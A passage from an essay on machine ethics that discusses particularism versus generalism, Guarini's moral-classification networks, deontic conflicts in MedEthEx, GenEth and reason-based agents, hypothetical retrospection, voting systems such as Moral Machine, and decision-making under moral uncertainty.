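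*Virtue and reason III* (2019), a set of lecture notes, describes McDowell's further argument from hard cases. Two people who disagree can run out of reasons, until one of them can only say, "You just don't see it." According to the argument, if moral verdicts followed from principles by deduction, the two people would just not have been clever enough to work out the answer, and the case would not really be hard. This is not convincing, because a question can be settled by deduction and still be very hard. Mathematicians spend decades on questions whose answers follow from axioms they all accept.

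McDowell's use of Wittgenstein has a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that arguments of this kind seem to apply wherever people use concepts, so they don't pick out anything special about morality. If even "add 2" is uncodifiable in this sense, then machines already cope well with something uncodifiable. McDowell's other claim, that any code anyone writes will turn out to have exceptions, matters most for machines. He doesn't prove it, but says that the opposite should seem quite implausible "to an unprejudiced eye", which is unlikely to persuade anyone trying to write such a code.

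### Reasons that change sides

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy offers an explanation of why moral codes keep running into exceptions. Jun Kyung You retells one of Dancy's examples in *Moral Artifacts*. A man hits a woman with his car, then visits her in hospital and pays for special care. This is to his credit, and the more trouble he takes, the better he looks. But if he is doing it to seduce her away from her partner, the same visits and payments count against him, and taking more trouble makes him look worse.

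Dancy calls his view holism about reasons. A feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The philosopher W. D. Ross had already abandoned exceptionless rules about what to do all things considered, but he thought that some features, such as an act's expressing gratitude, always count in its favour, even when something else outweighs them. Dancy rejects that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates holism with a funny remark, whose humour is usually a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, rather than an outweighed one. If the mood is too sombre, its humour may be a stronger reason than usual.

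Dancy concludes from holism that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles, a position called particularism. If he is right, that is a problem for MedEthEx, which assumes that preventing harm always counts in favour of an action and that only the amount varies.

Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, reply that better principles can include the exceptions. Holism means that context changes how a feature counts, but the changes may still follow a pattern. Kant, on one reading, thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. On that view, a principle determines when happiness is a reason.

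You replies on the particularist's behalf that there would be too many exceptions to write down. The driver might be paying for the woman's care to stop her suing him, for example, and nobody who first praised him had thought of that. But "care counts in his favour if he gives it for her sake" excludes both the seducer and the man who is afraid of a lawsuit, and it is short enough for a child to learn. The generalist therefore has the stronger argument in this example. However, it is much harder to establish whether he is acting for her sake than whether he paid the bill, so somebody has to judge his motive to apply the rule.

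Other generalist repairs have the same drawback. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" contains an unstated clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one on the facts at hand. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong in normal conditions, which don't include a board game whose players have agreed to deceive one another. Both suggestions may well be right about how people use principles, but a programmer can't write "and that's it" into a system without some way of checking for everything else that might matter.

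Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have a stronger argument for generalism. They argue that wise people deal reliably with situations nobody has met before, which is hard to explain unless a finite number of considerations matter and affect one another in regular ways. Some particularists answer that moral skill fails in completely new circumstances. If McKeever and Ridge are right, a moral pattern exists even where nobody can state it, and a machine might learn the pattern from examples.

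### Guarini's networks

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles. A neural network is a set of connected numerical units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the outputs match a set of examples. The programmer writes rules for the training but no moral rules. If good judgement can't be put into rules, that alone doesn't prevent a network from judging well, because the network doesn't depend on being given moral rules.

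The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this in 2006. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes how he trained a network on 22 short cases. Jack killing Jill was classed as permissible if it saved innocent lives, for example, but not if it made him a lot of money. The network was then relatively good at classifying another 38 cases. But it could acquire a bias for or against one sex if the training cases did not show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. As with Wittgenstein's pupil, the examples can fit more than one lesson. If only Jack kills for money in them, they fit "killing for money is wrong" and "killing for money is wrong for men" equally well.

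Wallach adds that the network could not derive a principle from its cases or give reasons for its verdicts, and that Guarini thought a fuller moral agent would need to. Guarini also tried reclassifying cases by comparing pairs that differ in a single feature. If the verdicts on a pair differ, that feature may explain the difference, and a person who finds it irrelevant has reason to change one of the verdicts. According to You, Guarini found that he could explain the reclassifications by supposing that each feature counts in only one direction and may be outweighed, but that he could not explain them without any principles.

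In a later version, Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Each involved Jack, Jill and either killing or allowing to die, with motives and consequences from a list of fourteen. He trained the network to classify allowing someone to die in order to be free of an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. He then examined the 24 internal units that represent each case before the network produces a verdict. By one statistical measure of distance, the representation of a case of killing to be free of a burden was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones, although the network classified the case as impermissible.

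Guarini tested the features separately to find out why. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless blank, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and was free of a burden, the verdict was "permissible". When he entered a killing with no other details, which had not been among the training cases, the verdict was "impermissible". The network behaved as if killing counted against an act and freedom from a burden counted for it. Guarini calls these implicit contributory standards. He takes them as evidence against the strongest kind of holism, which holds that killing to be free of a burden counts only as an indivisible whole.

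The result is neat, but it mainly shows that a network picks up the patterns in its trainer's verdicts. With different verdicts, it could probably have learned that killing sometimes counts in favour. Much of the judging is also already done in the list of phrases. Someone who enters "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" has already decided that it was self-defence and left out everything that doesn't matter. McDowell compares this part of judging to perception, and Guarini had done it before the training began. His experiment supports the idea that a network can combine moral considerations without a stated rule, but it does not test whether a network can find them in an ordinary situation.

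Guarini calls a list of conditions surveyable if it is short enough to serve as a premise when someone reasons about what to do. A trained network is a finite set of numbers, so in one sense it codifies whatever it does, but nobody could use those numbers as a premise. Particularists and generalists mostly agree that two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way. This implies that there is an enormous list pairing every set of facts with the right verdict, though neither side would call that list a moral principle. A network would only have to approximate the list, which it could do even if McDowell is right that no one will ever write a satisfactory code.

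### Whether examples are enough

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, think that Aristotle's ethics and machine learning suit each other. Aristotle held that the young lack practical wisdom because they lack experience, so a machine should acquire it by learning from realistic cases. Berberich and Diepold suggest three sources of feedback for the machine: other people's reactions, its own review of its past actions, and the example of good people. Their argument works if a machine can improve at acting virtuously with practice, as it does at other tasks. They deliberately leave aside whether such a machine would be moral or only simulate morality.

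The philosopher Joris Graff is more doubtful. In *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024), he argues that moral competence requires moral sensitivity, an uncodified practical skill in recognising which features of a situation matter and how. Emotion plays a part in this skill, since a doctor who felt nothing when her patient mentioned his friend might not notice that he had said anything important. Graff also thinks that people can learn properly from moral examples because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the background of common needs, reactions and activities that makes some ways of applying an example to new cases seem natural. A system without that background has only the examples and may generalise from them in ways nobody wanted.

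Guarini's biased network fits this description, but so do many people. Whole societies have concluded from the examples around them that the same act is worse when a woman does it, so sharing a form of life does not guarantee that people learn the right lesson. Language models, unlike Guarini's network, train on a vast written record of human reactions. Graff can reply that reading about a form of life is different from taking part in one, though how much this difference affects the verdicts is partly an empirical question. He makes an exception for restricted domains of public morality, where sensitivity matters less. Ranking applicants for public housing by published criteria might be such a domain, but talking to a frightened man about his friend is not.

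Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, grant for the sake of argument that a machine could be as good as a nice teenager, with what Aristotle called natural virtue, meaning sound habits without practical wisdom. Such a teenager does well in familiar situations but insists that a promise is a promise. Suppose someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then gets a chance to fulfil a lifelong wish to hear the band Primus, but would have to stay away overnight. Some adults would forgive him for breaking the promise. Groff and Symons expect that a trained system could not make this judgement, because it has no non-arbitrary way of ranking different kinds of value.

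They support this with their own regress argument. A hospital system might learn respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another. When the two conflict, something has to determine which comes first. A third set of examples might do that, but the system may then need a way to rank what it learned from that set too.

This is a good argument against a system that learns its values separately, but a much weaker one against a system that learns from verdicts on whole cases, because those verdicts already reflect how people traded the values off. Guarini's network needed no extra training set to deal with killing and freedom from a burden together. Groff and Symons could answer that the wisdom then belongs to the people who supplied the verdicts. They do say that a trained system tends towards conformism, since its outputs follow what is normal or probable in its data, and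 that it can't reflect critically on the principles behind its training. One of their examples is DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which was trained to follow 19 rules but could not decide between them when they conflicted. Newer chatbots will discuss which of two principles should take priority, so the claim now needs evidence about whether these discussions involve critical reflection.

### Brains and regularities

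Groff and Symons also argue that practical wisdom is by definition a power that can't be turned into a program or into specifiable sequences of stimulus and response. On their account, a machine learning system only ever extends regularities or follows rules, so no improvement in training could give it this power.

But a wise person's brain is a physical object too. If brain cells follow physical laws, exact or statistical, then regular processes can produce practical wisdom in at least one kind of thing, so running on such processes can't by itself disqualify a computer. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) set out to explain moral knowledge and learning in terms of neural networks, which is roughly the kind of explanation needed here.

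Groff and Symons would not accept the premise about brains, because they reject the view that causation is just regular sequences of events. On their Aristotelian view, things have powers, scientific laws describe how things with those powers behave, and some powers don't show themselves in regular ways. This position is consistent, but it makes their conclusion about machines depend on a disputed theory of causation. Readers who think that physics covers brains could just as well conclude that neither humans nor machines have practical wisdom as Groff and Symons define it.

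McDowell does not need to go that far. His thesis is that nobody can state moral understanding as a set of principles. This could be true even if every neuron obeys physical law, since those laws would describe neurons without using concepts such as kindness. The reply from the brain makes it hard to rule out moral judgement in every possible machine, but it provides no evidence that training on written cases produces the same kind of system as a brain.

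Churchland's later essay *Rules* supports the point with the example of lions, which hunt together and share the kill. He regards this as a striking example of distributive justice in animals that have neither language nor stated rules. McDowell, by contrast, thinks that people call a lioness courageous only by courtesy when she defends her cubs, because she acts on instinct, whereas a kind person acts as she does for the reason that the situation requires it. Both agree that moral ability is not a matter of having rules, but McDowell thinks that it also requires acting for a reason. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, accepts that his network cannot, on its own, explicitly represent reasons or offer them to itself or to anyone else.

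## Rule-based systems faced with conflicting duties

A doctor has a duty to prevent a patient from dying of a curable illness and a duty to respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment. A programmer can write both duties as rules, but when both apply to the same case, the most obvious logic for reasoning about duties no longer works.

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission, and the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put it into its modern form in 1951. Three principles of its standard version matter here:

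1. If A is obligatory, then not-A is not obligatory.
2. If A is obligatory and B is obligatory, then "A and B" is obligatory.
3. If A is obligatory and A logically implies B, then B is obligatory.

Let A be "the doctor tries again to persuade him". Her duty to prevent harm makes A obligatory, and her duty to respect his refusal makes not-A obligatory. But by principle 1, if A is obligatory then not-A isn't, so the system contains a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could derive any obligation, including ones unrelated to the patient.

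Dropping principle 1 doesn't help. By principle 2, the doctor ought to both press the man and not press him. Doing both is a logical contradiction, which implies every statement, so by principle 3 every act becomes obligatory, including giving the antibiotic to the healthy visitor in the corridor. This misdescribes her situation. She has two particular duties and can meet only one of them. She has no duty to do the impossible, and neither of her duties concerns the visitor.

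Some philosophers would say the logic is right and the description of the case is wrong. Kant held that two duties never conflict, although two grounds of duty can, and then the stronger ground determines what the duty is. On this view the doctor has only one obligation and has to find out which. That may be true of her final verdict, but standard deontic logic cannot express the two grounds she is comparing.

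The losing duty also seems to leave something behind, which philosophers call a moral remainder. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that someone who acts for the best in a conflict can reasonably regret the duty she didn't meet. If the doctor presses the man and he turns out to have thought everything through, she probably owes him an apology. If she accepts his refusal, she still has a reason to come back in the morning. In the standard logic the losing obligation would be false, and it's hard to see why anyone should apologise for not meeting it.

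Williams proposed giving up principle 2. Dropping principle 1 as well lets both obligations stand without absurd consequences, but it doesn't tell the doctor which one to follow. The people who built the systems below wanted them to give that advice.

### Duties scored by ethicists

W. D. Ross proposed in 1930 that conflicting duties are prima facie duties, each of which is binding unless a stronger duty opposes it in the same case. Someone who has promised to meet a friend may break the promise to help the victims of an accident. The promise still counts, so she feels some compunction and ought to make it up to the friend. Ross gave no formula for finding the stronger duty and left that to judgement.

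MedEthEx's builders derived its formula from ethicists' verdicts by inductive logic programming. This machine learning method searches for a logical rule that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Anderson, Anderson and Armen report that four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the other 14 cases.

The principle uses the differences between the two actions' scores. For the man with the infection, pressing scores 4 points higher than accepting on both preventing harm and doing good. Pressing scores −1 on autonomy, which is 3 points lower than accepting if his refusal is fully autonomous and 2 points lower if fear has taken over. Under the learned principle, the doctor should press when the difference on autonomy is at least −2 and either the difference on harm is at least 1 or the difference on good is at least 3. She therefore tries again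 if fear has taken over and accepts his refusal if it is fully autonomous.

The rule does not add the duties up. If it did, the total would be 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 in favour of pressing, and the man's settled refusal would be overridden. Since 4 is the highest difference the scale allows, no amount of harm can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal. That conviction was already implicit in the ethicists' verdicts, which the program condensed into a short rule.

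*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to start without a list of duties. Ethicists enter a case and decide which features matter, to what degree, and which of two actions is better. The program begins with a rule under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum differences until the rule no longer produces any verdict the ethicists rejected. If this also eliminates a verdict they accepted, the program adds an alternative clause to restore it.

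Their worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave him in control. In the second, he drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. In the third, the driver is speeding to a hospital, and the ethicists add features for keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. In the fourth, there is a bale of hay in the road and another vehicle close behind, and they widen the scale for harm and for collisions. After these four cases, an action counts as preferable if it does better by at least 1 on either staying in lane or preventing a collision. A further clause covers actions that are not much worse on lane-keeping, autonomy and harm.

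This interim rule can produce a conflict of its own. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control would steer him back. Under the rule, taking control is preferable because it does better at keeping the car in lane, whatever happens to the child. Leaving him in control is also preferable because it does better at preventing a collision. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, which is close to the doctor's position under deontic logic. Anderson and Anderson call the rule's results for untested cases provisional. Ethicists could repair the rule by entering this case with the right answer, but someone would have to think of the case before a car encounters it.

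GenEth does have a good way of showing that its vocabulary is too small. If two cases have identical scores and opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicists must either name a feature that differs or use a finer scale. Suppose they have scored the religious patient and the man whose friend died alike, but want the doctor to accept the first patient's refusal and press the second to reconsider. They might add the feature "rests on a mistake about the facts". This works only for cases that they have entered with a verdict. A new patient with a new kind of reason would still get scores on the old duties and a definite answer, and as with Kant's regress, somebody has to notice that the scores don't fit him.

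The overridden duty remains in the record as a −1, and the doctor can trace the overriding clause back to the cases the program derived it from. But the −1 has no effect on anything that happens afterwards. Ross thought that the friend is owed something, and a rule for ranking two actions cannot represent that.

Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object to this kind of restriction because deciding not to act is also a moral matter. If the adviser on the ward stays silent, the refusal stands by default, and the man probably dies. But a doctor there can decide instead, so silence is less dangerous on the ward than it would be in a fast-moving car.

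### Reasons that defeat one another

One consideration can override another without either being given a score. In the default logic of the American philosopher John Horty, a reason is a rule that holds unless something defeats it, and an order of priority determines which rules can defeat which. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) adds this logic to a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward.

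The agent delivers parcels across a narrow bridge in a simple grid world. People wander around, sometimes fall into the water, and drown if nobody pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. The agent faces a dilemma when one person is drowning and another is blocking the way to the rescue.

The agent has two rules: if someone is on the bridge, wait, and if someone is drowning, rescue them. It also has the information that it can't do both here. The logic then looks for a set of rules that exactly matches the rules that are binding once the agent adopts that set. A rule is binding if the facts trigger it, nothing in the set contradicts it, and no triggered rule of higher priority defeats it. There are four candidates:

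- The empty set fails, because the facts trigger both rules and nothing in the set excludes either.
- The set with both rules fails, because the agent can't follow both.
- "Wait" alone passes if neither rule has priority, since waiting excludes rescuing.
- "Rescue" alone passes for the same reason.

If rescue has priority, it defeats "wait", and only the last set passes. With or without a priority, no set contains both conflicting conclusions, so they cannot cause an explosion.

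When neither duty has priority, Horty's framework allows two readings of the case. On the first, waiting and rescuing are each obligatory, but doing both is not, which is roughly what Williams wanted. On the second, the only obligation is to do one or the other. Baum and colleagues use the second reading, and their agent picks between the two sets at random. This treats a dilemma as a free choice between acceptable acts, but a person who let someone drown because of a coin toss would be unlikely to describe it that way.

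The priorities come from a "moral judge", who may be human. When the agent does something wrong, the judge names the obligation it should have met and the reason for it. The agent adds the rule if it was missing and ranks it above every rule it was following at the time. This interface is natural because people criticise one another in this way. But a single correction creates a strict priority for all later cases. Suppose an agent on the ward accepted a refusal, and the judge replied that it should have pressed the patient because his death was preventable. It would then press every patient who refused a cure. If the judge then corrected it for pressing the religious patient, each rule would rank above the other.

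Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to later research. But this judge may have been consistent, since the two patients differ and he could have been right both times. To teach the agent this, he would have to name the difference as a new reason. GenEth would have prompted him to look for that difference, but this learning procedure does not.

In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Saarland University), Dargasz (2025) built and tested a first version. A hand-written module replaced the human judge and trained the agent to put rescue first. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 of 1,000 test runs, and the agent carried out the rescue every time. It pushed someone off the bridge in all 44 conflicts it met, and never without a conflict. The agent therefore followed the priority it was taught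 without exception, but the programmer had decided in advance whether one should push a bystander into dangerous water to reach someone else. Dargasz concedes that using a judge with fixed rules is in tension with the hope of building such agents without access to any ethical truth.

The agent's ranking also ignores how likely a rescue is to succeed. In one variant, where a person in the water had a 0.3 chance of drowning at each step, the agent failed to save the drowning person in most runs, but its priorities stayed the same. Dargasz sees some merit in this, because an agent that maximises reward might suddenly change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 0.10 to 0.11, a difference that probably has no moral significance. But she also accepts that consequences should be able to count. An agent that pushes one person into the water to attempt a rescue that will probably fail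 seems to be making a mistake that most bystanders would see at once.

Once "wait" is defeated, it has no further effect. The ordinary rescue rule applies to the person the agent pushed, and by the judge's standard in these experiments, the agent should first rescue whoever fell in earliest. The person it pushed has no better claim to rescue than a stranger who slipped. A programmer could add a rule that responds to having pushed someone, perhaps by requiring the agent to report it or make amends. The remainder would then come from that separate rule rather than from the defeated duty.

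*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, extends the idea to AI agents in general. GRACE has a moral module that uses reasons to work out which types of action are permissible. A second module contains the original AI agent, which pursues its goals within those limits, and a guard blocks actions that don't comply. The paper's example is an imaginary therapy chatbot that starts with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes.

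A patient writes to a chatbot that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The chatbot has no rule about harm, and the only rule that applies is to keep his location private, so it does nothing. A rule-based system can fail this way when a case falls outside its vocabulary. An overseer can then teach the chatbot that it should report foreseeable harm and that this duty outranks privacy, but the correction comes too late to help the first patient.

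In the next example, the patient adds that he doesn't want anyone to intervene. The moral module has been taught that reporting the risk outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked reporting against a patient's wishes. The module therefore permits both reporting and not intervening, and the original agent chooses between them. Jahn and colleagues suppose that the agent calls for help because this suits its purpose as a therapist, and that the guard checks whether the number belongs to an emergency service.

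This is close to the dilemma on the ward, where protecting a life conflicts with respecting a refusal. GRACE is meant to separate moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals, but here it leaves the hardest moral choice to the original agent, which pursues the goals. This is better than choosing at random in one respect, because the agent can estimate how serious the danger is. But a chatbot whose owners had trained it to keep patients talking might decide not to intervene for that reason, and the guard would have no basis for blocking that decision.

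### Choices one could still defend

A third repair, which the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, leaves the duties unranked. Before acting, a person imagines each way that things might turn out and asks whether she could then defend her choice. Suppose she can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If she tosses and loses, she can still say that the chance was worth taking, but if she takes the apple, she has to admit that she gave up an even chance of something far better.

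Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. For each possible outcome of an action, the program constructs an argument in favour of the action from the standpoint of that outcome, and lets the outcomes of other actions attack it. An attack succeeds if the outcome broke a moral principle that the attacking outcome did not, and if the action was also more likely to break it than the alternative. The second condition protects people who were unlucky. For a utilitarian principle, the program compares both the good each outcome brings and the expected good of each action. An action is permissible if all its outcomes survive. If no action meets this test, the program chooses the one whose surviving outcomes have the highest total probability.

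The ward example used invented figures of a 0.9 chance that the man dies without the drug and a 0.3 chance that his refusal rests on a mistake. Suppose a second conversation would correct any mistake and the drug would then save him. If the doctor accepts his refusal, he dies with probability 0.9. If she presses him, there is a 0.3 probability that he takes the drug and lives, a 0.63 probability that he refuses and dies, and a 0.07 probability that he refuses but survives.

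If only his survival counts, a doctor who accepted his refusal and lost him has no defence, since pressing him offered a better chance. A doctor who pressed him can defend herself even if he dies. Suppose the programmer adds a principle against pressing a man who had properly made up his mind. Pressing breaks this principle in the outcomes where he goes on refusing, which have a total probability of 0.7. The defensible outcomes then have a probability of 0.3 for pressing and 0.1 for accepting, so the program recommends pressing. If the programmer had instead worded the principle to forbid pressing any competent patient who refuses, no outcome of pressing would be defensible, and the program would recommend accepting.

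Kolker and colleagues' own test has the same structure. A student asks an automated library for help the night before an exam, and the system can see that everyone else on the course has borrowed the same book. Recommending it raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but uses the other students' data without permission. If passing is all that matters, the program recommends the book. Adding a rule against misusing data leaves every outcome of recommending the book open to attack, while ignoring it is still defensible if the student passes anyway. The program then ignores the book, because doing so has a 0.3 chance of a defensible outcome and recommending it has no chance of one.

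People had to supply everything in that calculation: the possible outcomes, their probabilities, their value and the list of forbidden states. An outcome that nobody listed can't be used to attack anything. If the doctor's outcomes leave out the man's sister, who may never trust the hospital again, the program won't consider any reproach from her. Kolker and colleagues leave generating outcomes automatically to future work. They also sort values into classes, so that a higher class always beats a lower one and nobody has to decide how many apples a holiday is worth. They admit that this goes wrong when someone gives up a lifetime's supply of apples for a tiny chance of the holiday.

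Of the three repairs, this one shows the most of the conflict. A result of 0.3 means there is a 70 per cent probability that somebody could fairly reproach the doctor, and the graph of attacks shows on which principle. This is useful to someone who has to answer to others for a decision, as Arendt thought people who judge must. But Hansson avoids the word "regret" and asks only whether the decision was flawed given what was known. A doctor whose decision was not flawed in that sense can still owe the man an apology.

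### How much testing there has been

Some of the 48 machines in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey may never have existed as programs, since the survey included machines that were only described in detail. According to Kolker and colleagues, the survey also found that few of the systems dealt with uncertainty about outcomes. Two philosophers and a computer scientist failed to agree on which type of ethical theory four of the papers used, which makes it difficult to test whether the machines in those papers follow their theories. When the surveyors sent their classifications to 45 authors, 18 replied and 12 of those proposed changes, mostly minor ones.

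GenEth was better tested than most. Its builders tested its principles with what they called an Ethical Turing Test, in which ethicists agreed with the system's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 per cent. This is a respectable result, but GenEth had derived its principles from ethicists' verdicts, so the test mainly shows that the principles generalised without straying far from professional opinion.

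Testing has improved somewhat since the survey, though less than one might expect. Kolker and colleagues varied the values and principles in a single invented scenario. Dargasz ran thousands of simulated episodes and compared her reason-based agent with one that learned from a single combined reward. After a change in where people could fall in, the single-reward agent rescued people in only 61 of the 791 runs in which someone was in the water, while the reason-based agent needed only its rescue component retrained. This is evidence about engineering, but the programmer had still written the standard of right action. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations and plan studies with human overseers. Neither they nor Dargasz has yet tried such an agent with a human judge who might change his mind, or with a patient who gives a reason that isn't on the list.

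## Weighing moral considerations with numbers and probabilities

Under a strict priority between duties, the severity and likelihood of a harm make no difference. The bridge agent that Dargasz trained, for example, kept putting rescue first even when the rescue would probably fail. A system that weighs harms with numbers can avoid this fault by giving more weight to graver and likelier harms, but somebody has to decide what each number measures.

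Suppose the advisory system on the ward uses the figure 0.6 to work out whether the doctor should press the man with the infection to reconsider. The figure could be a share, if 60 per cent of people in a survey said that pressing him would be wrong. It could be a credence, or degree of belief, if the doctor is 60 per cent confident in a moral view on which pressing him is wrong. Or it could be a weight, if the system counts the man's autonomy at 0.6 and his welfare at 0.4. All three differ from the probability that his refusal rests on a mistake, which is a question of fact.

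If 0.6 is a share and the system follows the majority, it advises the doctor to accept the refusal.

Now suppose 0.6 is a credence. Pressing scores −10 on the view that forbids it. The doctor has a credence of 0.4 in a rival view, on which saving his life matters most and pressing scores +20. Accepting scores 0 on both. The average score for pressing, weighted by credence, is

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = +2.

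This is more than 0, so a system that goes by the average recommends pressing him, although the doctor thinks pressing is probably wrong.

If 0.6 is the weight on autonomy, the advice depends on the patient's state of mind. On MedEthEx's scale, if his refusal is fully autonomous, pressing him scores 3 points lower on autonomy than accepting his refusal. If harm and benefit are combined into a single welfare score, pressing scores 4 points higher on welfare. The total is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 4 = −0.2, which narrowly favours accepting. If fear is driving his refusal, the gap on autonomy is only 2 points and the total is +0.4, which favours pressing him.

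The numbers also change for different reasons. Another survey could change the share, a good argument could change the credence, and whoever configures the system could change the weight at any time. Researchers sometimes merge them anyway. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, let the credence in a moral theory stand for the proportion of people who endorse it, and add that the credence may also express one person's confidence. But in a country where 95 per cent of people approve of slavery, a visitor has no reason to be 95 per cent confident that slavery is permissible. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) do argue, in *Moral Uncertainty*, that people should become less sure of a moral view when equally thoughtful people reject it, but they don't suggest that counting a view's supporters gives the right credence.

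### Deciding by vote

In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built the best-known system that decides by vote. They used answers that 1.3 million people had given on Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed. From each visitor's choices, the program estimated how much that person cared about features such as the number of people saved, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. It then averaged these estimates into a model of the whole electorate, and in a new dilemma it picked the outcome that this electorate would choose. (Arendt's enlarged mentality is not an average of this kind.)

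The case for voting is that people disagree about ethics, a carmaker has to program something, and the public has a better claim to settle the matter than the carmaker's engineers. Most critics attacked the questions on the website. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that such dilemmas have received far too much attention, because a car will almost never foresee one accurately and still be unable to avoid it. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people, given an option that Moral Machine had not offered, wanted cars to treat all human lives equally whatever the person's age, sex or status.

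Szabo and Modgil add an example of a vote that leaves out an alternative. Suppose people vote that a car in a narrow tunnel should swerve into the wall, killing its passenger, to avoid killing three pedestrians. In a slightly wider tunnel, the car could scrape along the wall instead, which might injure the passenger and would seriously injure one pedestrian. Some of the voters, who were asked only about the narrow tunnel, might no longer demand the passenger's death, even if scraping the wall did more harm overall.

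Asking better questions would resolve these criticisms, but a vote still leaves out the voters' reasons. If 60 per cent of people object to pressing the patient because they assume he understands the risk, their votes don't show what the doctor should do when a patient doesn't understand it. Delphi, a later language model trained on people's verdicts, has the same problem.

### Acting on several moral views at once

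MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord ask what people should do when they are unsure which moral view is correct. They define an option's choiceworthiness, on a given theory, as the strength of the reasons for choosing it. When the theories' scores are comparable, they recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Expected choiceworthiness is the average that came to +2 for pressing.

A simpler policy would be to follow the most likely view. MacAskill and colleagues object that the result then depends on how one counts views. Suppose the doctor learns that the view against pressing comes in two versions, which agree about this patient but disagree about organ donation. If she divides her credence equally between them, each gets 0.3, and the most likely single view is now that she should press him, even though nothing about the patient has changed. She can avoid this problem by choosing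 the option most likely to be right, which is again to accept his refusal.

But asking only which option is most likely to be right ignores how wrong each one might be. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, a doctor called Susan has to choose between three drugs and doesn't know whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. The first drug is the right choice if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. They think she should choose the third because it avoids the risk of doing something extremely wrong, even though she is certain it isn't the best choice.

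They also argue that people already average over factual uncertainty, and often can't tell it apart from moral uncertainty. Sophie is sure that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt may be about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. Similarly, when the doctor wonders whether fear has made the man's refusal less than fully his own, her question is partly about his mind and partly about what autonomy requires.

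These are good arguments for taking the stakes into account, but they allow extreme scores to dominate the average. Suppose the doctor has a credence of 0.001 in a view on which accepting a curable patient's refusal is as bad as a massacre, with a score of −100,000. This lowers the average for accepting by 100 points, and her other moral beliefs about the case no longer make any difference. Szabo and Modgil call such outcomes fanatical.

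Szabo and Modgil propose adjusting credences to the circumstances. Their example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot can save either an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a store of insulin in the left-hand room that many diabetics may need. The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism, on which the robot should do whatever produces the most well-being, and 0.4 for a rule that it should go where someone is in immediate danger. Because the robot has too little time to work out reliably whether the blockade will last, they multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 for the left-hand room. After they rescale the two credences to add up to 1, utilitarianism has about 0.13 for that room and the rule about 0.87.

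The method can choose an option that every moral theory under consideration scores lower. In a variant with two kinds of utilitarianism, both score the insulin above the patient, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. But because each room now has its own credences, the averages are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil suggest this is not necessarily a fault and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

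A simpler explanation is that they have mistaken the robot's uncertainty about the blockade for a reason to doubt utilitarianism. A utilitarian would allow for that uncertainty by giving the insulin a lower score. They could reply that a robot short of time may be unable to correct the score, but then it would presumably struggle to choose the right multiplier too.

### Whether different theories share a unit

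The advice to press the patient also assumes that −10 on one view and +20 on the other are in the same unit. Within a single theory, gambles can show how large one difference in score is relative to another. If a theory treats saving one person for certain as being as good as an even chance of saving two people or nobody, then saving the second person adds as much choiceworthiness as saving the first. But gambles fix only the ratios between these differences, so doubling all of a theory's scores doesn't change what it recommends.

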